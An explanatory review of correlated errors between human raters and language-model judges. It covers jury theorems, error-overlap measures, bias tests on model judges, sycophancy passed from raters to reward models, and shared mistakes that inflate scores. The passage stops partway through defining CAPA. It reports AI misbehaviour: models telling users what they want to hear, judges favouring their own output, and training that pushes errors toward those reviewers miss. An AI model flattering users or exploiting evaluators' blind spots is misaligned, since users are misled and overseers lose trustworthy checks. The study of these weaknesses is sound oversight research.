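# Correlated errors in human and language-model evaluators: shared biases, how they arise, and which evaluation designs withstand them

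## What correlated errors are and how they are measured

Evaluators judge the work of AI systems. They can be people, called raters, or language models, called model judges. They choose the better of two chatbot answers, mark claims true or false, or read the log of an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer) and decide whether it did anything unsafe. Two evaluators have correlated errors when they are wrong on the same items more often than their separate error rates would produce by chance. This matters to developers because they often use a second evaluator to catch the first one's mistakes, and the second will miss any mistakes it shares with the first.

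The verdicts are used to train AI systems as well as to grade them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, raters compare pairs of outputs. Developers fit a reward model that predicts the raters' preferences, then train the assistant to score well on it. Developers can now also prompt a language model for a verdict, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) note in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for safe advanced AI. Shah and colleagues expect models to do most of the judging, because paying people to check every action of a powerful system would cost too much.

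As AI systems improve, their outputs get longer and harder to check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) warns that raters who can't tell good work from bad end up rewarding work that only looks good. Amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, means using AI to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge alone. Shah and colleagues aim for feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect. Their example is a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify it, but if a second AI points to a few suspect lines, a lawyer can quickly judge whether those lines are a flaw.

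Developers combine evaluators by having several model judges vote, giving a person an AI assistant, or splitting the items between a person and a model. These arrangements help to the extent that the evaluators make mistakes on different items.

### Random and systematic error

Some errors are random slips. A rater misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong button, and would probably have got the item right an hour later. A majority vote corrects more of these errors as raters are added. If every rater errs on 20% of yes-or-no items, independently of the others, the majority vote is wrong on 10.4% of items with three raters and about 2% with nine.

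Other mistakes recur with every rater. Suppose a fifth of the answers in a batch cite court cases that don't exist, the citations look right, and no rater looks anything up. Each rater is again wrong on 20% of items, but so is the majority vote of nine raters, or of nine hundred. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic human error in a training signal. Irving (2025) argues in *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* that an oversight procedure can overcome noise in human answers by asking often enough, but has to find different questions where people are systematically wrong.

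One rater's systematic error can still average out across a panel. A rater who dislikes bullet points will mark them down every time, but a colleague who likes them will partly cancel the effect. Voting can't remove the part of a bias that all the raters share. A shared blind spot is a kind of mistake that all the evaluators in use tend to miss.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The idea that more votes give better decisions has a precise form, which the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement. An odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Assume competence: every voter is right with the same probability p, and p is greater than 1/2. Assume also independence: knowing that one voter is right tells you nothing about whether the others are. Then the probability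 that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. The last part follows from the law of large numbers, since in a big enough group the share of correct votes settles at p, which is above one half. (With p below 1/2 the same reasoning runs the other way, and each added pair of voters makes the majority worse.)

Evaluators who never talk to each other can still cast correlated votes, because common causes can affect them all. They may see the same evidence, use the same concepts and methods, or sit in the same hot and noisy room. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, make this point about courtrooms. Under Condorcet's assumptions, a large enough jury would be almost certain to reach the correct verdict. But jurors all hear the same body of evidence, and adding more jurors does not correct flaws in that evidence.

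Sorting items by their common causes does not repair the theorem. Votes may well be independent again among items that are misleading in the same way, but competence now has to hold within every group of items, and most evaluators are more likely wrong than right on the misleading ones.

A hypothetical panel illustrates how much correlated errors can limit the accuracy gained from a majority vote. Suppose 80% of items are clear, and each evaluator is wrong on 5% of them, while the other 20% are misleading, and each evaluator is wrong on 80% of them. Within each group, errors are independent. Each evaluator is then right on 80% of items overall. A majority vote is right on 81.5% of items with three evaluators but only 80.4% with nine. As the panel grows further, its accuracy falls towards 80%, because a very large panel gets nearly every clear item right and nearly every misleading one wrong.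 Nine evaluators with the same 20% overall error rate but fully independent errors would reach 98%.

### Measuring the overlap

If two evaluators are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no items and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of items. That share rises to 12% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Out of 1,000 items | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
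|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Exactly one wrong | 320 | 160 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 120 |

Both evaluators are as accurate as before, but they disagree on half as many items, so there are fewer cases where a second opinion could flag a mistake. Their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right. Two independent evaluators are wrong on 5.9% of the items they agree on (40 of 680), compared with 14.3% for the correlated pair (120 of 840).

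To compute such figures from real data, researchers begin with a reference label for each item, meaning the answer they count as correct. The error indicator for an evaluator on an item is 1 if the verdict differs from the reference label and 0 if it matches. Each evaluator thus becomes a list of zeros and ones. The phi coefficient is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two such lists. Writing a and b for the two error rates:

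φ = [P(both wrong) − a × b] / √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

For the pair in the table, phi is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5. Phi is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when both evaluators fail on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, prefers phi to Cohen's kappa, a widely used agreement score that corrects for chance, because kappa mixes together how common errors are and how much they overlap.

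Model judges that agree closely with people can still share errors with each other, so this calculation is needed even when agreement is high. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of language models on riddles from many cultures, each model judge agreed with human annotators about as closely as the annotators agreed with each other. Yet the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors and were jointly lenient towards the strongest models. Both judges accepted 9% of the answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that the humans had rejected.

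Phi can understate shared errors when two evaluators have different error rates. If one errs on 5% of items and the other on 40%, phi cannot rise above about 0.28, even if the second repeats every mistake of the first. Phi can therefore be low even when the weaker evaluator never corrects the stronger one. On tasks with three or more possible labels, phi also counts two evaluators as jointly wrong when they give different wrong answers, even though their disagreement would reveal that at least one of them had made an error.

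Excess joint error is the top half of the phi formula on its own: P(both wrong) − a × b. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, use it for pairs of human and AI verdicts. In the worked example it is 8 percentage points, or 80 extra double failures per thousand items. The attraction is that it connects directly to what a human check can achieve. Call the share of items on which the human is right and the AI wrong the correction opportunity. Then:

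correction opportunity = P(human right) × P(AI wrong) − excess joint error

If two evaluators are each wrong on 20% of items, the first is wrong and the second right on 16% of items when their errors are independent, and on 8% when their errors correlate at 0.5. In the correlated case, both are wrong on 12% of items rather than the 4% expected under independence, an excess joint error of 8 points. This excess shrinks as error rates fall, so comparing it across an easy task and a hard one is risky. Two evaluators who are wrong on the same 2% of items have an excess of just under 2 points, which looks much better than 8 even though neither ever corrects the other.

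For panels, the usual summary is the effective number of votes: how many independent evaluators would carry as much information as k correlated ones. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people who live near each other give similar answers. When k error indicators have the same variance and an average pairwise correlation of φ̄, the variance of their mean is 1 + (k − 1)φ̄ times what it would be under independence. Dividing the head count by that factor gives:

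effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ̄)

When the errors of two evaluators have a phi correlation of 0.5, their two votes are worth 1.33 independent votes. Nine evaluators with the same average pairwise correlation (φ̄) are worth 1.8, and adding more can't raise the total above 1/φ̄, which is 2 in this case. Kohli measured the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes for nine model judges from seven model families.

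This number doesn't measure accuracy, so nine judges who flip coins would count as nine votes. It also relies on the assumption that all pairs of judges are roughly equally correlated, and an average can hide patterns such as two tight clusters of judges. Kohli checks for this by dividing k by the largest eigenvalue of the table of pairwise correlations, which doesn't require the assumption, and gets almost the same answer.

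A deeper limitation is that the formula uses only correlations between pairs of evaluators. In the invented panel above, with its clear and misleading items, any two evaluators have a phi of 0.5625, so nine of them amount to about 1.6 effective votes, and the majority is right on 80.4% of items. In a second invented panel, all nine evaluators return the same verdict on 56.25% of items, and that verdict is wrong 20% of the time. On the remaining items they judge independently, each with a 20% error rate. Individual accuracy, phi and effective votes are the same as in the first panel, but the majority is right on 87.9% of items. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) proves more generally that correlation's effect on accuracy varies. Positive correlation makes a jury less reliable in one of its models, and correlation has no effect in another family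 of cases. Effective votes are therefore a decent warning sign, but anyone who wants to know a panel's accuracy has to measure it.

All of these measures also average over items, so a blind spot that affects one item in a thousand barely changes them, however dangerous that item is.

### How evaluators come to share errors

There are at least five routes.

1. Some items are hard for everyone. A made-up reference with a plausible title, journal and year can get past a tired rater and a model without web access alike. The courtroom equivalent in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the witness who seems honest and is lying.

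2. Model judges learn from much the same text. *JABER* (2026), a proposal for quality control when people and models label data together, names model families, training data, prompts and evaluation criteria as things that pull judges' errors together when the judges have them in common.

3. Models learn from human preferences, and pick up human biases with them. Raters reward informative answers, which tend to be long, and Shah and colleagues suggest that tired raters may fall back on length itself as a sign of quality. A reward model fitted to their choices then favours long answers too, so it repeats the raters' bias when it should be checking it.

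4. People see an AI's verdict before giving their own. Shah and colleagues call the danger over-reliance: a rater who receives an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to it. An error that the rater has copied from the model overlaps with the model's error by construction.

5. Training searches for outputs that every evaluator accepts. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that optimising for human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This changes the items and leaves the evaluators as they were, so a phi measured on ordinary outputs before training may be far too low for the outputs that come after it.

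Bowkis and colleagues also give a reason to expect less overlap between people and models. They argue that AI agents make "alien mistakes" that don't resemble human ones. For example, a research agent might name a file scheming_test.py and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. They see this as a problem because reviewers may not think to look for such errors. But if models also make alien mistakes when they judge work, a person and a model should make a better pair of evaluators than two models. Shi and colleagues' results on safety tasks give this some support, since human and model errors correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two models. A correlation of 0.41 is still a lot of overlap. Two evaluators with 20% error rates would both be wrong on 10.6% of items, instead of 4% if their errors were independent.

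A correlation between evaluators' errors does not show what caused it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with a second kind of automated judge and found that the two kinds' errors were correlated. Possible explanations included overly literal reading of the grading criteria, unwritten conventions that the human raters followed, similar training, and a tendency to avoid top marks. The data could not separate these explanations, which call for different remedies. Switching to a judge from another vendor might reduce errors caused by similar training, but it would not fix errors caused by an unwritten convention.

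### Errors inside the reference labels

Unwritten conventions point to a problem with all of these measures. The error indicator records only whether an evaluator disagrees with the reference label, so it cannot show whether the label itself is wrong.

Wrong reference labels can hide correlation between the errors of models and people, and can make models that are right appear to have correlated errors. Suppose the reference label is whatever most raters chose, and most raters are wrong on 50 of 1,000 items. A model judge that makes the same 50 mistakes and no others scores 100%, so none of the errors it shares with the raters are counted. Two flawless judges are each marked wrong on those 50 items, and the phi coefficient between their errors is 1.

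Kohli faces a version of this problem. His main datasets treat the majority label from 100 annotators as correct, and he concedes that on contested items the majority may reflect a popular preference more than a right answer. Taking the majority removes random errors but leaves shared ones. Labels from models don't solve the problem either. Kohli decided against using a newer benchmark as a further check because some of its labels came from a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude, so using it to test judges from the same model families would have been circular.

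It is better to use labels from outside the group under study, such as an answer key, a calculation, or a check of whether a program runs. Shi and colleagues required labels to have expert or answer-key support and to be at least 90% accurate. That threshold is sensible, but it allows up to one label in ten to be wrong, and the excess joint error in the worked example was only 8 points. Correlations measured with labels near that threshold could therefore include considerable label error.

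The hardest cases have no outside label. Bowkis and colleagues describe tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a set of safety tests proves about a new model. These are the tasks for which people most want amplified oversight. In the discussion below Irving's post, a commenter asks how anyone could verify an assumed human error rate on questions with no ground truth. The reply is that more expertise and time will sometimes yield better answers, which researchers can use to estimate how often ordinary raters go wrong. This method would reveal mistakes caused by haste or ignorance, but not those that the experts also make.

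## People and language models judging the same flawed answers

Researchers can test whether people and models share a bias by planting a flaw in an answer and having both judge it. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) did this with crowd workers, better-qualified raters and two early model judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Both models are long obsolete, but the experiment is still useful, partly because it also tested people.

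### Planted errors in 2023

Wu and Aji took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write six versions of an answer to each. One version was correct. Three contained false claims, with either one minor error, about three minor errors, or about three major ones. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Major ones included bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The last two versions had no false claims, but one had spelling mistakes and the other had bad grammar. GPT-4 wrote each version at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited those where GPT-4 had failed to include the flaw.

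The judges saw two answers to the same question and chose the better one or called a tie. Every pair appeared in both orders, making 5,280 comparisons in total. GPT-4, Claude-1 and a pool of 377 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged all of them. Twenty "experts" judged a sample of 200. They held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so their expertise was in reading English more than in the subjects of the questions.

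Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Ratings stay near 1,000 when a judge has no clear preference, and a 400-point lead corresponds to ten expected wins for every loss.

| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
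| Three minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Three major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Bad grammar, no false claims, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The crowd workers hardly penalized false claims. Based on their ratings, they would prefer a correct answer to an equally long one with three major errors about 59% of the time, counting a tie as half, compared with 83% for the experts and 97% for GPT-4. The crowd workers even rated the long answer with major errors above the short correct one.

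GPT-4 and Claude-1 were better at spotting false claims, but both rated the true answer with bad grammar below the fluent answer with three major errors. The experts rated the true answer more than 200 points above the fluent one. If a developer had used Claude-1 to check GPT-4's ratings, Claude-1 would often have confirmed this mistake.

All four groups favoured longer answers, GPT-4 most strongly and the experts least. This wasn't obviously a bias, since a 100-word answer has room for more information than a 50-word one, and the models had instructions to consider the level of detail. But both models also rated a long answer with three minor errors above a short correct one, which is a clearer failure.

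GPT-4 and Claude-1 also tended to favour the answer shown first, while the experts tended to favour the second. The paper contradicts itself about the crowd workers, describing them as almost unbiased in its introduction but reporting a notable preference for the first answer in its analysis.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, GPT-4 rated the short correct answer (1158) well above the long one with three minor errors (993), reversing its overall ranking. The crowd workers' judgments barely improved. A narrower question helps a judge that noticed the errors but gave them too little weight, not one that never checked the facts.

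A year later, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared human and model judges again in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*. Fake references and rich formatting swayed both, according to the literature review in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026).

### Changing one feature at a time

A judge that picks a long answer may have picked it for its content rather than its length. To isolate a bias, researchers change one feature of an answer, keep the rest the same, and check whether the verdict changes. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) gives a simple example in which a false claim that phones die if charged past 100% is credited to a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." If a judge accepts the claim with the citation but rejects it without, the citation changed the verdict.

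Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, turned this idea into an automated test called CALM, which covers twelve biases. A judge chooses between two answers. Then either a language model rewrites one of them, for instance by padding it or adding a fake citation, or the researchers add something to the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer answer B. The judge chooses again. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same.

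Judges also change their minds when nothing has changed, so Ye and colleagues sent the original prompt twice and recorded the share of matching verdicts as the consistency rate. Lukassen and colleagues subtract one from the other:

excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

Subtracting the rate at which a judge changes its verdict on plain repetition can greatly reduce the estimate of position bias. In Ye and colleagues' data, GPT-4-Turbo changed 18.2% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places and 14.4% when the comparison was repeated unchanged, an excess of only 3.8 percentage points. For ChatGPT the excess was 34 points.

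None of the six judges in that first test resisted every bias tested. Claude 3.5 did best overall, yet it changed 39% of its verdicts when the prompt reported a majority opinion, compared with 8.5% when it was given the same prompt again.

Preference for one's own output needs a different test, because a judge's own answer might really be the better one. Ye and colleagues compared the score a judge gave its own answers with the scores other models gave those same answers. Qwen2 gave itself 7.64 out of 10 where the others gave it 6.58. ChatGPT was harsher on itself than the others were, at 5.21 against 5.72. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, had already included this bias among the six they tested on 16 models, and *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) extends the comparison to a full grid, in which six judges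 each answer 150 prompts and then score all 900 answers. (Judges may also favour other models that resemble them, which is a separate effect.)

Keeping the content fixed is the hard part. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) limits confounding by length by excluding pairs in which the rejected answer is more than twice as long as the chosen one, except when length is the bias under test. Other side effects are harder to exclude. Lukassen and colleagues point out that rewriting an answer in an angry or fearful tone may also make it less clear, and a judge would be right to mark it down for that.

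Ye and colleagues left human raters out of CALM to save money and avoid subjective labels. The test can therefore show that a model has a bias, but not whether people share it.

### The same tests on judges of 2026

In October 2026 Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of CALM's tests and three of their own on five current language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and on two older ones. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. They called a judge biased only if it clearly reacted wrongly to more than 5 prompts in 100 beyond chance.

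Position bias has nearly disappeared in the newer language models. The excess was at most 6 points for the five models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 points for the two older judges. None of the five counted as biased by a reported majority or by a famous model's name. Emotional tone and fake citations still affected them as much as before.

Several biases have changed direction, and the original CALM would have missed some of these changes. It pads the worse answer, so a judge biased against padding passes. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer instead, all five current models were biased against it. Fake citations had a similar effect. The typical decision model was right 66% of the time without a fake citation, 81% with one on the worse answer and 41% with one on the better answer. The current language models also chose the better answer less often when it carried a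 fake citation. Some of the citations were implausible, so penalizing them may have been reasonable, and a test with real citations would settle whether it was.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had judges score answers one at a time. Planted factual errors lowered GPT-5.1's average score from 9.20 to 3.38 out of 10, while padding lowered GPT-4o's by only 0.34 points. The direction fits the other results, but I would not rely on the size of the drop, because the researchers had kept only altered answers that GPT-4o scored at 9 or more, yet GPT-4o later gave those with factual errors an average of 4.00.

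Judges that give scores still react to what other reviewers supposedly thought. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested seven judges, mostly models from 2024 and 2025, on 4,500 questions. A note that 87% of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered the score from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, by an average of 1.56 points on a ten-point scale. A note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the score, by about half a point. Stronger models showed the same pattern more weakly. Averaged over all the unfavourable cues, GPT-4.1 lowered its scores by 0.36 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 0.85.

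The list of known biases is probably incomplete. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search for new ones in seven small judges and reported between 14 and 48 for each, such as overvaluing unusual information. It counted any rise in the error rate on altered answers as a bias, which is a low threshold. But the method also produced a harder benchmark, on which four of five strong judges did no better than random guessing.

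### People and models on the same altered pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models judged pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both answers in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, as did four reward models and three prompted language models.

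The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The exception was lists, where people chose the list version about as often as the reward models did. Models chose it 89.5% of the time. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, reward models slightly less often, and prompted models 75–85% of the time. Both kinds of model favoured vague answers much more than people did.

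Two 2026 papers suggest that models are also more sensitive to length than people. Xu and colleagues asked people to rate answers reworded for length or tone, and the rewording did not change their quality ratings. Llama-3.1-8B rated answers 0.60 points lower when they were reworded to an unfavourable length. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and models rated how verbose the same texts were. The models' ratings correlated with raw length at 0.87, and the people's at 0.44.

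The table shows the evidence for seven biases. "No matched evidence" means none of these experiments gave people and models the same test.

| Bias | People | Models | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Experts favoured the second answer in Wu and Aji's test; results for crowd workers conflict | GPT-4 and Claude-1 favoured the first; little effect in 2026 models | Not for experts; no matched evidence for 2026 models |
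| Length | Favoured fuller answers in 2023; ratings held steady under rewording in Xu and colleagues' test | Favoured fuller answers in 2023; 2026 models penalise padding | Yes in 2023; no matched evidence for 2026 models |
| Authority | Fake references swayed people in 2024 | Fake references swayed models in 2024; 2026 models turn away from them | Both swayed in 2024; no matched evidence for 2026 models |
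| Formatting | Favoured lists in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test | Favoured the same lists | Yes |
| Overlooked fallacies | Crowd workers missed many false claims; no matched evidence on faulty reasoning | GPT-4 missed fewer false claims; Ye and colleagues tested faulty reasoning on models only | Both missed false claims, crowd workers far more; no matched evidence on faulty reasoning |
| Majority opinion | No matched evidence | Strong in some 2024 models; below the threshold for bias in the 2026 models | Unknown |
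| Own output | No matched evidence | Five of six judges in 2024 scored their own answers higher than other judges did | Unknown |

Formatting is the only row with a plain yes, and that result comes from 2024 and 2025 models. The human column is nearly empty for the newest judges. This gap matters because the models have changed so much. People and models both seemed to like padded answers in 2023, but a developer who assumes they both still do would be wrong about the models.

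### Same direction, different items

Even an unqualified yes in the last column doesn't show that people and models misjudge the same items, because both may favor long answers but be misled by length on different items.

In Wu and Aji's data, crowd workers, experts, GPT-4 and Claude-1 all favoured longer answers. Yet Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected agreement score, was only 0.11 between crowd workers and GPT-4 and 0.09 between experts and GPT-4, compared with 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1. The 0.11 score does not show that crowd workers and GPT-4 made independent errors, because kappa covers all verdicts, right and wrong, and the number of crowd votes works out at roughly one per comparison. Crowd workers agreed just as little with the experts (0.08), so much of the disagreement could be random slips. A majority vote of many crowd workers would remove those slips and might well agree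 more with GPT-4.

Bharadwaj and colleagues took a majority of three judgments. People and reward models chose the flattering answer at similar rates but disagreed on 40.6% of the pairs. If people chose it half the time and the choices were unrelated, people and models would be expected to disagree on 50% of pairs, whatever the model's rate, so the overlap was real but small. The agreement on lists is also weak evidence of overlap. Two evaluators who each independently picked the list nine times in ten would disagree on 18% of pairs, and the reward models disagreed with people on about 15%. These pairs also have no correct answer, so they measure shared tastes rather than shared errors.

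The overlap on individual items is much stronger between models. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how likely each prompt was to change a verdict, and the estimates for decision models and for current language models correlated at 0.95. Some of this correlation arises because five of the eight decision models are fine-tuned versions of Qwen language models. The rest could arise because certain items are hard for any model, or because some rewrites changed more than the intended feature. Lukassen and colleagues note that only human judgements of the same items could distinguish between those explanations.

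### How models inherit a preference for agreement

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the best-studied bias that models may have learned from raters. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) traces it from the raters' choices to the reward model.

They began with 15,000 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the crowd workers' choices:

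P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does. Each α is that feature's weight in the choice, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. The crowd workers also favoured truthful answers.

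Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then used the reward model behind Claude 2 to compare a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and a truthful one. When the truthful answer only corrected the user, the agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time. When the truthful answer also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

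Crowd workers also chose between answers that agreed with a misconception and answers that corrected it with an explanation. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. People and the reward model did worse on the same groups of misconceptions, which is some evidence that they err on the same items. But the crowd workers didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so their errors came from failing to recognise well-written falsehoods, not from liking to be agreed with.

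The evidence that language models inherit sycophancy from human judgements has gaps. Claude 2's reward model was trained on AI judgements as well as human ones. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

Training can also enlarge a small preference. In a sample of the data behind Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. The trained reward models then disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs altered to vary jargon. Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated with being preferred at +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, so on average the model rewarded features that people slightly disliked when they saw them in isolation. Extra training examples that penalised the features cut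 the average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%, though disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, question how much of the agreement in preference data is a fault, since users who are right should be told so. They used a model judge to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They then subtracted how often the preferred answer was the less agreeable one from how often it was the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbot answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

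That weakens the claim that raters reward flattery across the board, but raters can still favor agreement when the user is wrong. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Training on Chatbot Arena would therefore encourage a model to agree with users even when they are wrong, while training on Community Alignment would not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking and reweighting the data by the validity of the user's claim before training on it.

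Removing human raters would not remove the problem. In the same paper, model judges graded a small Llama model during training, using criteria that stressed values such as empathy and social harmony, which the researchers had picked as likely to favour sycophantic answers. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the criteria played those values down.

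## Model judges that favour models with similar mistakes

Some model judges score their own answers too highly, so developers often use a different model as the judge. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model under test will mark the wrong answer as correct.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models (349 models, 12,032 questions), and Stanford's HELM, which includes commercial models (71 models, 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

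On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 matched on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

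A regression then estimated which features of a pair were associated with more overlap. The last three rows of the table give the change in overlap, in percentage points.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected from random choice | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation above average accuracy | +5.0 | +13.6 |

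On HELM, accuracy mattered much more than the developer. Two strong models from rival companies overlapped more than two average models from the same company. The architecture figure is hard to interpret, because many models on Hugging Face are fine-tuned versions of others, and two models with the same architecture may also share most of their training data.

The third dataset came from a hiring task in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the gaps between model and human ratings correlated at about 0.65, though flaws in the human ratings may explain some of that correlation. In a simulation, 20 firms each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed their top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared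 with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been poor fits for the job.

Newer models still make similar mistakes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of mostly easy benchmarks, errors correlated at 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam-style questions, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Choosing a judge from another developer therefore reduces the overlap in errors only slightly.

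### How shared mistakes inflate a score

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key and scored the other models against it. This judge makes two kinds of error: it gives credit for wrong answers that match its own, and it rejects right answers on questions it got wrong. The difference between measured and true accuracy is therefore:

inflation = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

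Suppose a judge that is right on 800 of 1,000 questions grades a model that is right on 700, and accepts only answers that match its own. Both are right on 660 questions and wrong on 160. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 160, the judge accepts 96 wrong answers and rejects 40 right ones, so the model scores 75.6% instead of 70%. If the model were closely related to the judge and they gave the same wrong answer on 90% of the 160, it would score 80.4%, slightly above the judge's own accuracy of 80%.

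In the real data, judges underrated models that were more accurate than themselves and overrated models that were less accurate. They overrated less accurate models from their own developer the most. A developer who tests a new model with an older, weaker judge could therefore underestimate the improvement. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge-model pair on questions with known answers.

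But their judge never reads the answers it scores. A real judge might detect a flaw in an argument even if it would have reached the same wrong conclusion. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested judges that do read the answers, using a new measure of how similar two models are.

### CAPA, a measure of similarity

The measure is called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. Unlike the phi coefficient, it distinguishes between two models that give the same wrong answer and two that give different wrong answers. It also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

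CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA measures the observed agreement on a question by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the results. This sum is how often the models would agree if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. CAPA uses the average over all questions.

Chance agreement corrects for accuracy, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Let p and q be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. For questions with n options:

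chance agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / (n − 1)

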